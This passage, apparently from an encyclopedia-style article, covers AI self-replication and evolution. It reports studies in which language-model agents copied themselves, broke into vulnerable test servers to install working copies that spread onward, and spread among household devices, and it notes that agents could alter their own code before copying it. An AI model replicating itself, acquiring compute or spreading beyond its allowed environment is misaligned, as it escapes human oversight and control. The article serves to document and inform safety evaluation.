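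He calls this possibility Lamarckian self-modification, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life. In his view, it would not be Darwinian evolution. The argument still applies to the model, however, because selection can act on any inherited difference that affects copying, whether it began as a random error or as something a parent learned.

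*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) includes both Darwinian and Lamarckian inheritance in a mathematical model of AI lineages. Selection among existing variants of a model or agent is Darwinian, while inheritance is Lamarckian when later models or agents receive improvements that earlier ones learned. The mathematical model also covers agents that control how much effort goes into searching for improvements, which resembles the earlier case of machines that redesign their successors.

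### Tests of copying in larger AI systems

Other researchers have tested whether larger AI systems can copy themselves, but not whether the copies evolve. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the abilities needed for copying, such as obtaining computing resources. The five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat, but succeeded at many of the components. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole process, requiring each system to produce a separate running copy with the same functions as the original. Of 32 systems, 11 did so on computers they could already access.

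More recent tests include spreading to new computers. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, three openly available models broke into deliberately vulnerable test servers and installed working copies of themselves, which could then do the same to other servers. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether small models could spread among household devices (reported in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*). Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

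In the Palisade tests, each copy received the full set of weights, so the last copy in a chain had the same weights as the first. Such copies can multiply without the inherited differences that selection acts on. But an AI agent consists of more than its weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a system as replicating itself only if it also copies its application code and software environment. If an agent altered that code before copying it, later copies could inherit the change even though their weights were identical.
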